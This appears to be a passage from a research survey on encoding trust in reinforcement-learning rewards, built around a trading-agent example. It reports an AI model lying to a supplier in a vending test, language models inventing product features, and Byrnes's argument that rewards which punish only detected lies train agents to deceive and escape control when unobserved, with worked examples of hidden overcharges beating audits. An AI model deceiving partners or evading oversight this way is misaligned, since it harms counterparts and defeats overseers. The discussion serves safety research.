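Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, used a more standard setup. They fixed the discount factor, kept the states, actions and workings of the environment unchanged, and considered only *stationary* policies, which choose actions based on the current state alone. They asked when a single Markov reward can rank all such policies exactly as an objective defined on several rewards does. They proved that if any single reward can do this, a weighted sum of the original rewards can too. The result is related to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi on when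 a group's utility has to be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

Suppose the trading agent deals with a new supplier in each exchange, and the designer scores a policy by its average resources or its average trust, whichever is lower. Always squeezing and always conceding both score −6. Choosing between them by coin toss in each exchange averages +1 for resources and +1 for trust, so it scores 1 and the designer ranks it above both. No single reward can produce this ranking. If a squeeze earns x and a concession earns y, the coin toss earns an average halfway between x and y, which can't be higher than both.

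In the same way, Skalse and Abate rule out lexicographic orderings, counting how many objectives reach a threshold, and maximising one objective subject to a minimum on another. The exceptions are degenerate cases, such as a minimum that every policy meets.

Whether a single reward is enough depends largely on what counts as expressing a goal. If the designer only wants one particular policy to be optimal, and that policy is stationary and deterministic, a single reward always exists. It can give 1 for the desired action in each state and 0 for anything else. Skalse and Abate set this version aside as rather trivial. They argue that learners in complex problems seldom find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. Another objection is that a designer who can write such a reward already knows the right action in every state, which leaves little for the agent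 to learn.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no Markov reward can express some sets of acceptable policies, even small ones. One type of counterexample can be adapted to trade. Suppose an agent visits two suppliers in turn and should give a discount to exactly one of them, no matter which. If "only the first" and "only the second" are both optimal, then giving and withholding the discount are equally good at each supplier, so giving it to both is also optimal. The problem goes away if the state records what happened at the first visit. Abel and colleagues also found efficient algorithms that decide whether a Markov reward can express a given task and construct the reward if it can.

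A single Markov reward can't always express caution about risk. Most people would take a certain 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. A standard way to model this caution is to maximise the expected value of a curved function of the return, such as its logarithm. Skalse and Abate proved that switching to another Markov reward can't produce this curve if the discount factor is at least 0.5. Under that condition, if two Markov rewards rank every conceivable sequence of states and actions in the same order, their returns differ only by a constant scale and shift. They note that exceptions are possible if one counts only the sequences that can occur in a particular environment. *Reward is enough* also allows rewards that aren't Markov, because its environment can use the whole history when it produces a reward, and this reduces the conflict between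 the two papers.

Skalse and Abate's third class of task concerns what an agent could still do, as in "always be *able* to return to the start". A trading version would be "never let a relationship reach a point from which it can't recover". An ordinary reward can express this for any one known environment. In the running example, it would penalise letting trust reach 0. But outside trivial cases, no single reward expresses the task in every environment, and real suppliers lose patience at different points.

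The abstract *The Reward Hypothesis is False* overstates the result by presenting the same three classes of task as a disproof of Sutton's claim. The proofs concern Markov rewards on a fixed description of the state. A designer who can add trust, past deals or running totals to the state can express some of the excluded goals with a reward, but not those that break the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, such as strict trust-first rankings and limits on averages.

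Using several rewards doesn't solve everything either. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of specifying an objective by which rankings of policies each can express. They assumed finitely many states and actions, stationary policies and, where discounting applies, a fixed discount factor. They found no method that was both more expressive than the rest and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. Multi-objective learning comes near the top of their ordering, but only because they let it use a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which is far more than one reward for resources and one for trust.

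Subramani and colleagues also proved that some lexicographic rankings of policies can't be represented by any single number, even one that depends on the whole policy. If trust comes first and is measured on a continuous scale, each level of trust would need its own interval on the number line to hold the different amounts of money that can go with it. There can't be that many separate intervals, because each would contain at least one fraction, and there are more levels of trust than fractions.

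### Whether future trade already puts a price on trust

These theorems do not address the most practical defence of a single reward, which is that an agent rewarded only for money will protect trust because trust brings future trade. The running example can test this defence under favourable conditions. The agent has ten exchanges with one supplier, has no replacement for that supplier, and can see the trust level. Its reward is resources alone.

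| Plan | Total resources | Discounted, γ = 0.95 | Discounted, γ = 0.9 | Final trust |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Squeeze at once | 8 | 8 | 8 | −1 |
| Always deal fairly | 10 | 8.03 | 6.51 | 15 |
| Two fair deals, squeeze, six fair deals, squeeze | 24 | 18.75 | 14.90 | 1 |

Whether an agent does better by squeezing the supplier at once or by dealing fairly depends on its patience. If the relationship eventually ends, fair dealing is slightly better at a discount factor of 0.95 and worse at 0.9. If the relationship has no end, fair dealing is better at 0.9 too, as shown earlier. So the defence of a single reward holds only if the agent is patient and the relationship is long, even when the supplier is irreplaceable.

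A patient agent would instead deal fairly eight times and squeeze twice, which earns 24, more than twice as much as dealing fairly throughout. The first squeeze can come as early as the third exchange, but the second has to wait until the tenth, when trust is back at 7.

No plan earns more than 24 without discounting. Each deal adds 2 to the sum of resources and trust, and trust starts at 5, so after ten deals the agent's resources equal 25 minus the final trust. Replacing a fair deal with a squeeze lowers final trust by 7, and replacing one with a concession raises it by 7, so final trust can be 15, 8, 1 and so on in steps of 7. A final trust of 1 gives 24. The next value down, −6, would require a last squeeze when trust was already 0 and the supplier had left. Skipping exchanges or losing the supplier earlier only reduces the total.

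The agent does value trust, then, but it builds trust in order to use it up by squeezing. This would be true even if the exchanges never ended. The agent could squeeze whenever trust reached 7, rebuild it with six fair deals, and repeat. That earns 14 in every seven exchanges, compared with 7 for fair dealing. Making the agent more far-sighted would not change this, because the further ahead it looks, the better the cycle compares with a single early squeeze.

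A defender could object that the supplier in this example is too forgiving. A real supplier would notice the pattern, and its trust would drop by more than 6 the next time or would stop recovering. *Reward is enough* allows for partners who adapt to an agent's past behaviour, and with a vigilant enough supplier, honest dealing could be the most profitable plan. But the supplier's vigilance protects only against what the supplier can detect. If the agent hides an overcharge so well that nobody ever finds it, the agent loses no future trade because of it.

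Whether the plan that earns 24 is a failure depends on why the company wants trust. If it wants trust only as a source of income, the agent has done what the company wanted, however the supplier feels about it. If the company also cares about keeping its word, or about how its suppliers fare, then the reward omits something the company values, and giving the agent more foresight won't fix that.

### Choosing by one number and learning from one number

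Much of the disagreement comes from running together two separate matters, how an agent makes its final choice and what information it learns from.

An agent that can take only one action at a time needs some way to choose it. A trust-first rule can do this without a single number, by comparing the options on trust and then on money. An agent could even choose without a complete ranking, by picking at random among the Pareto-optimal options. But Sutton's side has a strong case about the final choice, because if the designer wants choices under uncertainty to satisfy the four axioms, the agent will behave as though it maximised one utility, whether or not anyone writes that utility down.

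None of this requires the training signal to be one number. As Vamplew and colleagues explain in their post, a multi-objective agent receives separate rewards and may then combine them into a single number internally. In scalar learning, someone combines them beforehand, so the agent never receives the separate rewards.

When choosing for a single exchange, an agent that has learned how each deal affects resources and trust can adapt to new weights without any new exchanges. With the earlier weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it squeezes. If the company changes the weights to 0.25 and 0.75, the agent can recalculate the scores as −2.5 for the squeeze, 1 for the fair deal and 4.5 for the concession, so it switches to conceding. Adapting is harder over many exchanges, because long-run results depend on the whole policy, and the agent must have learned about several policies in advance.

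The post also describes forcing a more complicated rule into a scalar reward, such as earning as much as possible provided that trust ends above some minimum. Trust may cross that minimum and come back, so nobody can calculate the score until the last exchange. The agent therefore receives nine zeros followed by one number, which makes learning slow. If chance plays any part, the agent also needs the running totals of resources and trust to choose well. A designer who is already supplying these separate quantities might as well let the agent learn from them.

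A designer must also decide whether a rule applies to each run or to the average over many runs. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between a squeeze and a concession satisfies "trust must not fall" on average but breaks it in half the runs. An agent that receives only finished scores can pursue only the per-run version of the rule, while one that learns from separate rewards can pursue either version.

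Vamplew and colleagues say that multi-objective methods, which keep rewards separate, generally need more computation than single-reward methods, that the difference grows as objectives are added, and that the software for them is less mature. They estimated that multi-objective work made up less than 1% of reinforcement learning research at the time. A designer who is sure of the weights, expects them to stay the same and doesn't need to inspect the trade-offs can reasonably train on the weighted sum instead.

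## Measuring trust, and how a trust score can be gamed

In the running example, anyone can look up the trust figure, but a real designer who wants a separate trust dimension has to measure it. The designer could ask the supplier, but the supplier's answers may not match its conduct. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, note that people may report distrusting an AI system while still relying on it. Most methods therefore infer trust from a partner's behavior or from the agent's own record.

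### What a partner stakes

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, measured trust in dollars. Two strangers get $10 each. The first may send any part of it to the second, the experimenter triples that amount, and the second decides how much to return. They play once and anonymously, so the sender can't rely on a contract, a reputation or a threat. In the experiment, 30 of the 32 senders sent money, though a sender who expected a selfish recipient to keep everything would have sent nothing. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a teaching summary of the experiment, reports averages of $5.16 sent and $4.56 returned.

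In the game, the share of the $10 that the first player sends measures trust, and the share of the tripled money that the second player returns measures trustworthiness. A second player who gets $15 and returns $6 has a return ratio of 0.4. The first player breaks even at one third, and Yan and colleagues give 0.372 as the human average. They also had 20 language models predict this ratio repeatedly, using each prediction to generate the next set of examples, until each model's predictions settled on a default. GPT-4.1's predictions were closest to the human distribution, while those of GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast were lower than the human average.

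For the trading agent, the stake could be the value of the goods that the supplier ships before payment, as a share of the most it could ship. But the size of the stake doesn't show why the supplier took the risk. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, point out that senders lose money on average in many of these experiments, so people who sent money purely as an investment would keep making bad investments. Some of the money may be a gift, which researchers check for with a version of the game in which the recipient can't return anything. A supplier might also ship on credit because it has no other customers.

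The figures also depend on how the experimenter runs the game. Johnson and Mislin pooled 84 runs and found that differences in protocol explained about 40% of the variance in trust. Stakes may therefore not be comparable across marketplaces with different rules.

### What a partner spends on checking

A supplier who trusts a buyer sends fewer inspectors. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) builds a measure for AI agents on the same idea, that trust reduces checking. Four agents play a survival game, and each knows the answer to one of four arithmetic puzzles. They escape if one of them volunteers a password made of all four correct answers. In each round, an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to check another puzzle, or volunteer. A wrong password kills the volunteer, and if nobody volunteers, the game eliminates an agent at random.

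Three of the agents run on the model under test, and the fourth follows a script so that Chen can control how reliable it is. Some models check a lot whatever their teammates do, so Chen compares each model with a version of itself that remembers nothing from earlier games. Chen measures trust as how far the model's checking falls below that baseline.

| Model snapshot | Checks per game, no memory | Reliable teammate | One failure in the first game |
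|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

Four of the six snapshots cut their checking by roughly 60–85% when the teammate was always right. GPT-5.4-mini cut it less, and the small drop for Gemini 2.5 Flash could be due to chance.

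After a single early failure, only some models lost most of this discount, though Chen writes that such a failure "largely prevents" it. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the whole discount, Opus kept about 78% of it, GPT-5.1 kept 68%, and Sonnet checked no more than it did with a perfect teammate. After the failure, GPT-5.1 directed 48% of its checks at the teammate that had failed, up from 7% without memory, while the two Claude models spread theirs over the whole team.

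To see how trust breaks after it has formed, Chen had the teammate succeed in three games and then fail in two. Opus's checks rose to 2.51 per game and Sonnet's to 2.87. Recovery depended on when the failures happened. Sonnet aimed 57% of its later checks at the teammate when it had failed in the first two games, but 24% when it had failed in games one and five. A simple count of evidence would not predict this difference, especially since the second schedule includes the more recent failure.

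GPT-5.1 banked the most coins in every scenario, and Gemini 2.5 Flash banked the fewest by a wide margin. In the scenarios with failures, 99% of Flash's deaths happened because nobody volunteered. But the game is designed to penalise hesitation, and different payoffs could favour a more suspicious agent. The samples are small, with five runs per model for the reliable teammate and ten for each pattern of failure.

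Another weakness of using checking to measure trust is that a supplier looks very trusting once it stops inspecting deliveries, even though it no longer collects the evidence that would show whether its trust is justified.

### Ratings and past behaviour

Marketplaces usually rely on ratings, which combine many partners' reports into a score, but raters can report only what they notice. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, simulated a marketplace where language models write product listings and can invent features such as "fully waterproof". The platform sees only complaints, which some deceived buyers never make and some satisfied buyers make by mistake. The simulation assumes that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less. With the paper's settings, a deceived buyer is about 4.6 times as likely to complain about a seller with the lowest reputation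 as about one with the highest.

A single rating also hides which tasks the partner is good at. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) argues that it is wrong to treat an agent as equally trustworthy at every task, as one global score does, and proposes a score for each skill. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk work.

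A partner can also compute a score from its own record of an agent's behaviour. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, adapted an established method, the beta reputation system. After each negotiation, a language model counts the good and bad things that each counterpart did. Keeping a commitment is good and breaking one is bad, while a firm refusal counts as neither. If P and N are the accumulated good and bad evidence, then

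trust = (P + 1) / (P + N + 2)

Old evidence shrinks by 10% before each negotiation with any evidence adds one new unit, divided between P and N in proportion to the counts. A stranger starts with a score of 0.5. Ten wholly good negotiations raise it to 0.883, and one wholly bad one then cuts it to 0.774. The partner needs twelve more good negotiations to get back above 0.883. This happens even though the formula treats good and bad evidence alike, because a score near the top of the scale has more room to fall than to rise.

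The formula weights every negotiation equally, so it ignores how much is at stake. A buyer could deal fairly over ten boxes of pencils, then take advantage of the supplier over a year's worth of steel, and still score 0.774.

### When agents have a good score and don't use it

Sarker and colleagues also tested whether trust scores help agents reach agreements. Five parties, all language models, negotiated a deal on five issues, and four of the parties had to accept it. One party secretly wanted the talks to fail. The same parties met for 20 negotiations, and only their trust scores carried over from one to the next. Sarker and colleagues compared the beta system with a fixed rubric and with a free-form method in which each model chose its own criteria. They focused on Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-4.1-Fast, both with reasoning switched on, because the other models either agreed almost every time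 without trust scores or often accepted deals below their own minimum.

The models were good at finding the saboteur. In groups with two hard bargainers, 82.5–100% of assessments gave the saboteur the lowest trust by the fifth negotiation. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) similarly found that, in question answering, most of the models it tested identified their most reliable peer from past interactions over 90% of the time.

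But showing agents the scores didn't significantly raise the rate of agreement. The rate rose only when agents also received instructions on how to use the scores, and then mainly for Grok. In groups with one hard bargainer, Grok reached agreement in 45.5% of negotiations without trust scores and in 68.5% with instructions and either beta or free-form scores.

To test whether the instructions helped by producing better scores, Sarker and colleagues gave instructed Grok agents the scores that uninstructed ones had formed. In groups with one hard bargainer, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, depending on the scoring method, so the uninstructed agents had not been using all the useful information in their scores. Sarker and colleagues call this loss the trust–agreement gap. In groups with two hard bargainers, agreement rose by 3.5 to 8 points, which could be due to chance. Instructions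 with random scores produced no significant gain over having no scores.

Gemini's scores were the most accurate, but it benefited less. In about 90% of its failed negotiations with two hard bargainers, one honest party had joined the saboteur in voting down an acceptable deal. That party usually distrusted the saboteur, but it almost never realized that its own vote would decide the result. A trading agent with an accurate trust column could fail in the same way if its choices don't depend on the column.

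### Being trusted and deserving it

An untrustworthy player can still receive the full $10 in the trust game. All the measures above, apart from the return ratio, record how much others rely on an agent or how its conduct looks to them. An agent rewarded for a high score can therefore earn the reward either by deserving trust or by appearing to deserve it. When Claude Opus 5.5 lied to a supplier about a competitor's price in Andon Labs' vending test, the supplier matched the false price, so a trust measure based on that supplier's behaviour would have shown no harm.

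More trust isn't always better for the partner either. Yan and colleagues warn that maximising trust in language models encourages people to rely on them too much. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends measuring whether people delegate, check and intervene when they should, not just whether they approve.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a more general argument in *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025). He calls a reward *behaviourist* if it depends only on what an agent visibly does and on the state of the world, and not on what the agent is thinking. Almost all rewards in the field are of this kind. An overseer can penalise only the lies that someone detects. Training therefore consistently rewards "follow the rules unless you can get away with it", but rewards "follow the rules" inconsistently because some violations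 earn more reward. Byrnes expects a capable agent to end up with the first motive. He also expects that motive to generalise, so that the agent would take any opportunity to escape human control if it were confident that nobody would catch it.

In the running example, suppose the supplier notices a squeeze only half the time. The squeeze then yields (+8, −6) when the supplier notices and (+8, 0) when it doesn't, for an average of (+8, −3). Its plain sum is now 5 and the fair deal's is still 2, so they no longer tie. Counting losses double used to make the squeeze score lower than the fair deal. Now the squeeze scores −4 or +8 with equal probability, which averages 2, the same as the fair deal.

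The tie breaks if the agent can spend 1 unit of resources to hide the squeeze, so that the supplier notices only one time in ten. The average score under the same rule is then 5.8, which makes hiding the squeeze the best way to earn the reward, even though nobody rewarded the agent for hiding anything.

Keeping resources and trust separate doesn't correct errors in how trust is measured. If the supplier mistakes a hidden squeeze for a fair deal, its trust rises by 1, and the agent's record shows +7 resources and +1 trust, after the 1 unit spent on hiding. A fair deal would give +1 for each. Even a strict trust-first rule therefore prefers the squeeze, since the two deals tie on trust and the squeeze yields more resources.

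One squeeze either leaves trust at 5 or lowers it to −1, so the supplier leaves half the time. The average change of −3 can also mislead, because a reader who sees only the average would expect trust to fall to 2 and the supplier to stay.

### Larger penalties, audits and delays

If the supplier notices half of all squeezes, doubling the trust penalty for those it notices brings the average back to −6. Yang and colleagues use this principle in their marketplace. Their penalty grows with a seller's reputation to offset the lower chance of complaints, and it ignores complaints below a certain level so that honest sellers don't suffer for mistaken ones. The platform has to assume how fast detection falls as reputation grows, because it never sees the lies that buyers miss. A larger penalty also doesn't deter a squeeze that the agent knows nobody will notice.

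Yang and colleagues' results fit part of Byrnes's account. Under competitive pressure and with no penalty for lying, models told to be honest still invented product features at rates of 63–80%. They invented far fewer when doing so reduced their sales and a short note prompted them to reconsider after their rating fell. Yang and colleagues call this restraint self-interested. They changed the models' prompts but did not train them on the penalty, so the experiment doesn't show what motives such training would create.

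Audits catch some of the squeezes that the supplier misses. Suppose the company inspects a random fifth of its agent's deals and records the full −6 for every squeeze it finds. With losses counted double, an ordinary squeeze then averages 0.8, which is less than the fair deal scores. The hidden squeeze still averages 3.64, and the company would have to audit more than 35% of deals to make it score worse than the fair deal.

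Byrnes doubts that catching an agent changes what it wants. A prisoner who has been punished for several failed escapes will still leave if the guards are gone and the door is open. In the same way, he argues, an agent caught in a test learns which squeezes get caught and still likes the ones that don't. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied in the comments that overseers only have to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them. Byrnes answered that he was arguing about what the agent would want to do if it were sure of getting away with it, not about whether it would ever get the chance.

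For a company that only wants its suppliers treated fairly, Shah's standard is more useful, as long as the agent can't predict the audits. Byrnes's worry becomes more serious if the company later moves the agent to a market without audits, or if the agent gets better at hiding things than the auditors are at finding them.

Delayed scoring gives hidden squeezes time to surface. If half of those that the supplier misses are discovered within a year, a company that waits a year before scoring trust will record an average change of −4.5 instead of −3. But the agent must then learn from year-old results, and some overcharges never surface. Waiting can also reward longer deceptions. Shah pointed out that training should encourage a devious plan only if it succeeds within the period that the reward covers, and that this period is currently short. A year-long period covers plans that a weekly score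 would not. Byrnes thinks that a sufficiently capable agent would make long plans anyway, just as a ten-year-old can have a 30-year career plan.

A company can also score the agent's conduct directly, because it often knows things about a deal that the supplier doesn't. For example, its records may show that the agent claimed a fault in goods that were fine. A separate column for such breaches would catch cases where the agent exploited a supplier without losing the supplier's trust. The records have to come from a source the agent can't edit, and they cover only the kinds of misconduct that someone thought to track.

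Byrnes hopes for rewards that depend partly on an agent's thoughts, as he believes human social instincts do. A commenter on his post objected that an agent could learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity too. Byrnes partly agreed and said his pessimistic argument applies to at least some rewards of this kind.

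## Where trust can sit in a learning agent

Once the company can measure its supplier's trust, even imperfectly, it has to decide how the trading agent should use that measure. The company can put trust into the reward, so that the agent scores more when trust rises. It can leave the reward unchanged and include the trust level in the agent's state, along with prices and stock. Or it can use trust to set how much other parties' gains and losses count in the agent's score. Researchers have recently built agents of all three kinds, mostly in simulated social dilemmas.

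### Reputation inside the reward

In a group, an agent's *reputation* is a trust level that combines several partners' judgements. Designers usually write the rules for judging by hand. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2025) let the agents learn those rules with a method called LR2.

The simulation has 400 agents on a square grid. In each round, every agent chooses to cooperate or defect, and plays that choice against its four neighbours. The hardest of the games is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0. If only one agent defects, it gets a temptation payoff T, which is more than 1, and the cooperator gets a negative payoff S.

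Each LR2 agent has two policies. One picks an action based on the agent's own reputation and its neighbours' reputations. The other gives each neighbour a mark between 0 and 1, based on what the neighbours did. An agent's reputation P is a running average of the marks it receives. The marking policy is also learned, with no built-in rule that cooperation deserves a high mark. It favours marks that lead neighbours to behave in ways that increase the marker's reward, with a small penalty for disagreeing with other markers.

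Reputation then scales the payoff:

reward = β × payoff + (1 − β) × P × payoff

With β at 0.5, an agent with a perfect reputation keeps its whole payoff and an agent with a reputation of 0 keeps half. Suppose T is 1.3 and all the neighbours cooperate. A defector with a reputation of 0 gets a reward of 0.65 per neighbour, while a cooperator with a reputation of 0.9 gets 0.95. Cooperation therefore brings a higher reward once the neighbours have learned to mark accurately. By the end of training, defectors' reputations were below 0.1.

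Ren and colleagues also trained agents that could see reputations but were rewarded with the plain payoff. The table gives the share of cooperative choices after training.

| Agents | T = 1.1, S = −0.1 | T = 1.3, S = −0.3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| No reputation, only neighbours' past actions | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Reputation observed only | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Reputation observed and in the reward (LR2) | 1.00 | 0.98 |

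In the mild game, seeing reputations was almost enough to make the agents cooperate. In the harsher one, they cooperated only when reputation also changed their reward. As Ren and colleagues raised the temptation further, even agents using LR2 had more trouble identifying cooperators, and cooperation eventually died out.

LR2's reward is still a single number, so it hides trade-offs just as a sum does. A payoff of 8 with no reputation and a payoff of 4 with a perfect reputation both give a reward of 4. The formula would not protect the supplier in the running example. A squeeze has a payoff of 8, so it scores at least 4 however bad the agent's reputation becomes, while a fair deal scores at most 1. The method works in the prisoner's dilemma partly because the temptation to defect is small compared with the reward for cooperating.

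LR2's formula also causes a problem when payoffs are negative. The trading agent loses 6 in resources when it concedes. The formula counts this as −6 for an agent with a perfect reputation but only −3 for an agent with none, so the well-regarded agent has a stronger reason not to concede. *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to LR2 and points out that early in training cooperators often meet defectors, and the formula then penalizes reputable cooperators most.

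### Reputation as information

Song and colleagues' own method, COOPER, leaves reputation out of the reward. Each agent keeps a private rating of every other agent, from −1 to 1. In each round it does three things:

1. It combines its ratings with those that its neighbours in a social network share, which the paper calls gossip.
2. It plays a game with a random partner, and its action depends on the ratings.
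3. It revises its rating of that partner, using their last two encounters.

The agents learn how to gossip, how to act and how to rate, all from the game's payoffs. In the main test, an agent could give up 0.3 so that its partner gained 0.5. Ten agents on a network with a few well-connected members cooperated 72.6% of the time.

The result depended a good deal on the conditions. With the same amount of training, cooperation fell to 39.8% among 30 agents and 33.6% among 60, perhaps because gossip takes longer to spread through a larger network. When agents could share false ratings, cooperation fell from 72.6% to 47%. It was only 38% when every agent started with the top rating, because good partners could not stand out. Removing gossip reduced cooperation, and removing the revision after each encounter prevented it altogether, since gossip alone is not grounded in direct experience.

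Only payoffs shaped the ratings, so they didn't have to mean trust in the ordinary sense. In one network where every agent was linked to every other, agents lowered a partner's rating by about 1 after cooperating with that partner and raised it by about 1 after defecting. They cooperated with partners rated above −0.3 and defected against those below −0.6. Two such agents start with ratings of 0 and cooperate, which lowers both ratings to −1. Both then defect in the next round, which returns the ratings to 0, and the cycle repeats. Each earns 0.2 in one round and nothing in the next, half of what they would earn if both always cooperated. The ratings help the pair coordinate, but they depend on what the rater did, so they are a poor guide to who deserves trust.

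Song and colleagues argue that this pattern is stable because a player gains nothing by breaking it. In their example, a player who defects out of turn gains 0.5 and then loses 0.3, for the same total of 0.2. But they train with a discount factor of 0.99, which reduces the later loss to 0.297, so defecting gives a very slightly higher total.

COOPER agents learn to maintain their reputations when doing so increases their reward. Song and colleagues placed one among agents that defect against anyone rated 0.5 or lower. It learned to cooperate often enough to pass that threshold, and when it held a well-connected position, cooperation spread to the others. In a mixed group, it cooperated slightly less with partners who always cooperate, because they would not retaliate. It still cooperated with them most of the time, because the rest of the group would have heard about open exploitation. A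 supplier that never retaliates would likewise have to rely on other suppliers hearing how it was treated.

### An agent's trust in its surroundings

The word "trust" can also point in the other direction, from the agent towards everyone else. *Emergent Trust Learning* is an add-on for existing learning agents that Chen, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *In Trust We Survive*, designed for games with shared resources. Each agent holds a number between −1 and 1 for how well its surroundings have treated it, and changes that number after every step:

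change in trust = α × support − β × dissatisfaction + γ × (long-run trust − current trust)

*Support* measures how favourable the latest outcome was, such as how much food remained, and *dissatisfaction* measures harm or unfairness. The last term pulls trust back towards its long-run average. The constants α, β and γ set the strength of each effect. The agent receives no messages and doesn't need to identify the others.

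Trust in this system affects how much the agent relies on what it has learned. When trust is above 0.5 and the situation is stable, the agent follows its learned behaviour with probability 1 − ε, where ε is its current exploration rate. Otherwise, it does so with probability ε. The exploration rate rises when trust swings widely and falls slowly when it doesn't. The reward includes only what the agent collects for itself, not trust or cooperation.

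Chen and colleagues tested the system in a grid world where agents harvest tiles that need time to recover. Over 30 runs, agents with the add-on had fewer conflicts over tiles than the same learners without it and left more resources on the map. So conflict can fall even when the reward is purely selfish, at least where overuse soon hurts the agents that cause it.

They also built a tower with an agent on each of four floors. A platform starts at the top with four units of food, and each agent may take up to two before the platform moves down. All four can live if each takes one. The reward is the amount eaten, or −1 for starving, and the agents change floors at random after every round. Groups with the add-on succeeded more than 90% of the time, while two standard learning methods never reached stable cooperation. After 200 rounds of forced greed, the groups with the add-on returned to a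 success rate above 90% in about 3,000 rounds.

The tower result doesn't isolate the effect of trust, because the add-on also changes memory and exploration. Choosing randomly between zero, one and two units averages one unit, which is what the group can sustain, so extra exploration might explain some of the restraint. The success rate was also high and flat throughout ordinary training, which suggests the agents had little left to learn. The recovery from forced greed is better evidence that they adapted.

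For the trading agent, this kind of trust would record whether the supplier treats the agent well but miss the harm the agent does. After a squeeze, the agent has 8 more units and no reason to be dissatisfied, so Chen and colleagues' rule could raise the agent's trust in the supplier while the supplier's trust in the agent falls from 5 to −1.

### Knowing who distrusts you

An agent that observes how much others trust it has information about how they will respond. How it uses that information depends on its reward. *Do You Trust the Process?* (Balepur, Pei and Sundaram, 2025) simulates an aid organisation that offers goods such as solar panels to 15 households. A household's trust is a number between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that it accepts an offer.

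After each round, a household's trust becomes the average of its old trust and a score for how the organisation has behaved. The score gives 80% of the weight to the quality of the service the household has received and 20% to how equally the organisation has treated the household and its neighbours. The organisation's reward combines the quality and reach of its service with the budget it saves, and a weight c sets how much saving matters. Trust is not in the reward and matters only because a distrustful household may refuse the service.

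Balepur and colleagues compared an agent that knew nothing about trust with one that received each household's initial trust and one that estimated trust from acceptances and refusals. When saving and serving had equal weight and trust started low, knowing the initial trust levels helped the organisation earn more reward but did not make the distribution fairer or raise trust. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the agent may have used the information to withhold resources from households unlikely to accept them, but they did not test this separately.

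The hypothesis is plausible because withholding is efficient under that reward. If the agent expects one household to accept 90% of the time and another 20%, effort offered to the first is more likely to earn reward. But the second household then receives nothing, sees its neighbours do better, and loses more trust. An agent that observes trust can therefore treat distrust as a reason to give up on someone. The trading agent might likewise neglect wary suppliers.

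When trust started high, the informed agent instead improved fairness and trust but earned less reward. The agent that estimated trust usually did better on fairness and trust than the uninformed one, but it also earned the organisation less reward. Balepur and colleagues think its estimates were more cautious, so it avoided concentrating the service on one or two households. They ran each setting only five times, with a new network each time, so small differences between settings may be noise.

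Under these settings, the organisation also has little room to raise trust. The budget is 1 unit per round, so an equal share is 1/15 of a unit per household. If every household accepts its share, trust settles at 0.8 × 1/15 + 0.2, or about 0.25. If every household gets an equal but negligible amount, trust settles at about 0.20. A larger budget would give the organisation much more reason to build trust.

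### Help that nobody can see

Suppose the supplier quietly holds back stock so the agent can find it later. The agent benefits but cannot connect the benefit with the supplier. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) calls this kind of help a "hidden gift". The paper's test has no trust variable, but it is relevant to any agent that is supposed to learn trust from experience.

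Two agents move around a small grid with two locked doors and one key. Each agent gets a small reward for opening its own door, and both get a larger reward if both doors open. To earn the larger reward, the agent that uses the key first has to put it down for the other. An agent that finds the key can't tell whether anyone has held it before.

Malenfant and Richards trained agents with nine learning algorithms, and with every algorithm the agents ended up earning the joint reward less often than agents that acted at random. Some agents learned to open their own doors but then kept the key, while agents trained with other algorithms stopped opening doors at all. Telling the agents whether their own door was open and whether they held the key did not solve the problem.

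The researchers also gave each agent a record of its own last action. Agents trained with a simple policy-gradient method, which directly makes rewarded actions more likely, now did much better than chance, though their success varied widely between runs. The more elaborate algorithms still failed. Malenfant and Richards made the simple method's success more consistent by deriving a correction that accounts for the other agent's learning.

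The agents in this task couldn't work out which earlier action had produced the reward, a difficulty known as *credit assignment*. A larger reward would not address this, because generosity already increased the joint reward. The same problem can affect a trading agent whose reward includes long-term business. If a fair deal today brings a better offer three months later, the agent may never learn that one led to the other. A trust level that changes right after the deal gives the agent an earlier signal, but only for conduct that the supplier can see.

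### Trust as a dial

A designer can use trust to set how much weight an agent gives to others' outcomes, instead of rewarding trust. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emergence of cooperation* with 10,000 agents on a grid, each playing the prisoner's dilemma with four neighbours. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get 0 each. A lone defector gets 1 + b and its partner gets −b, so b measures the temptation to defect.

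An agent's reputation lies between 0 and 1. It goes up by a fixed step when the agent cooperates and down by the same step when it defects. The agent's score for a round is

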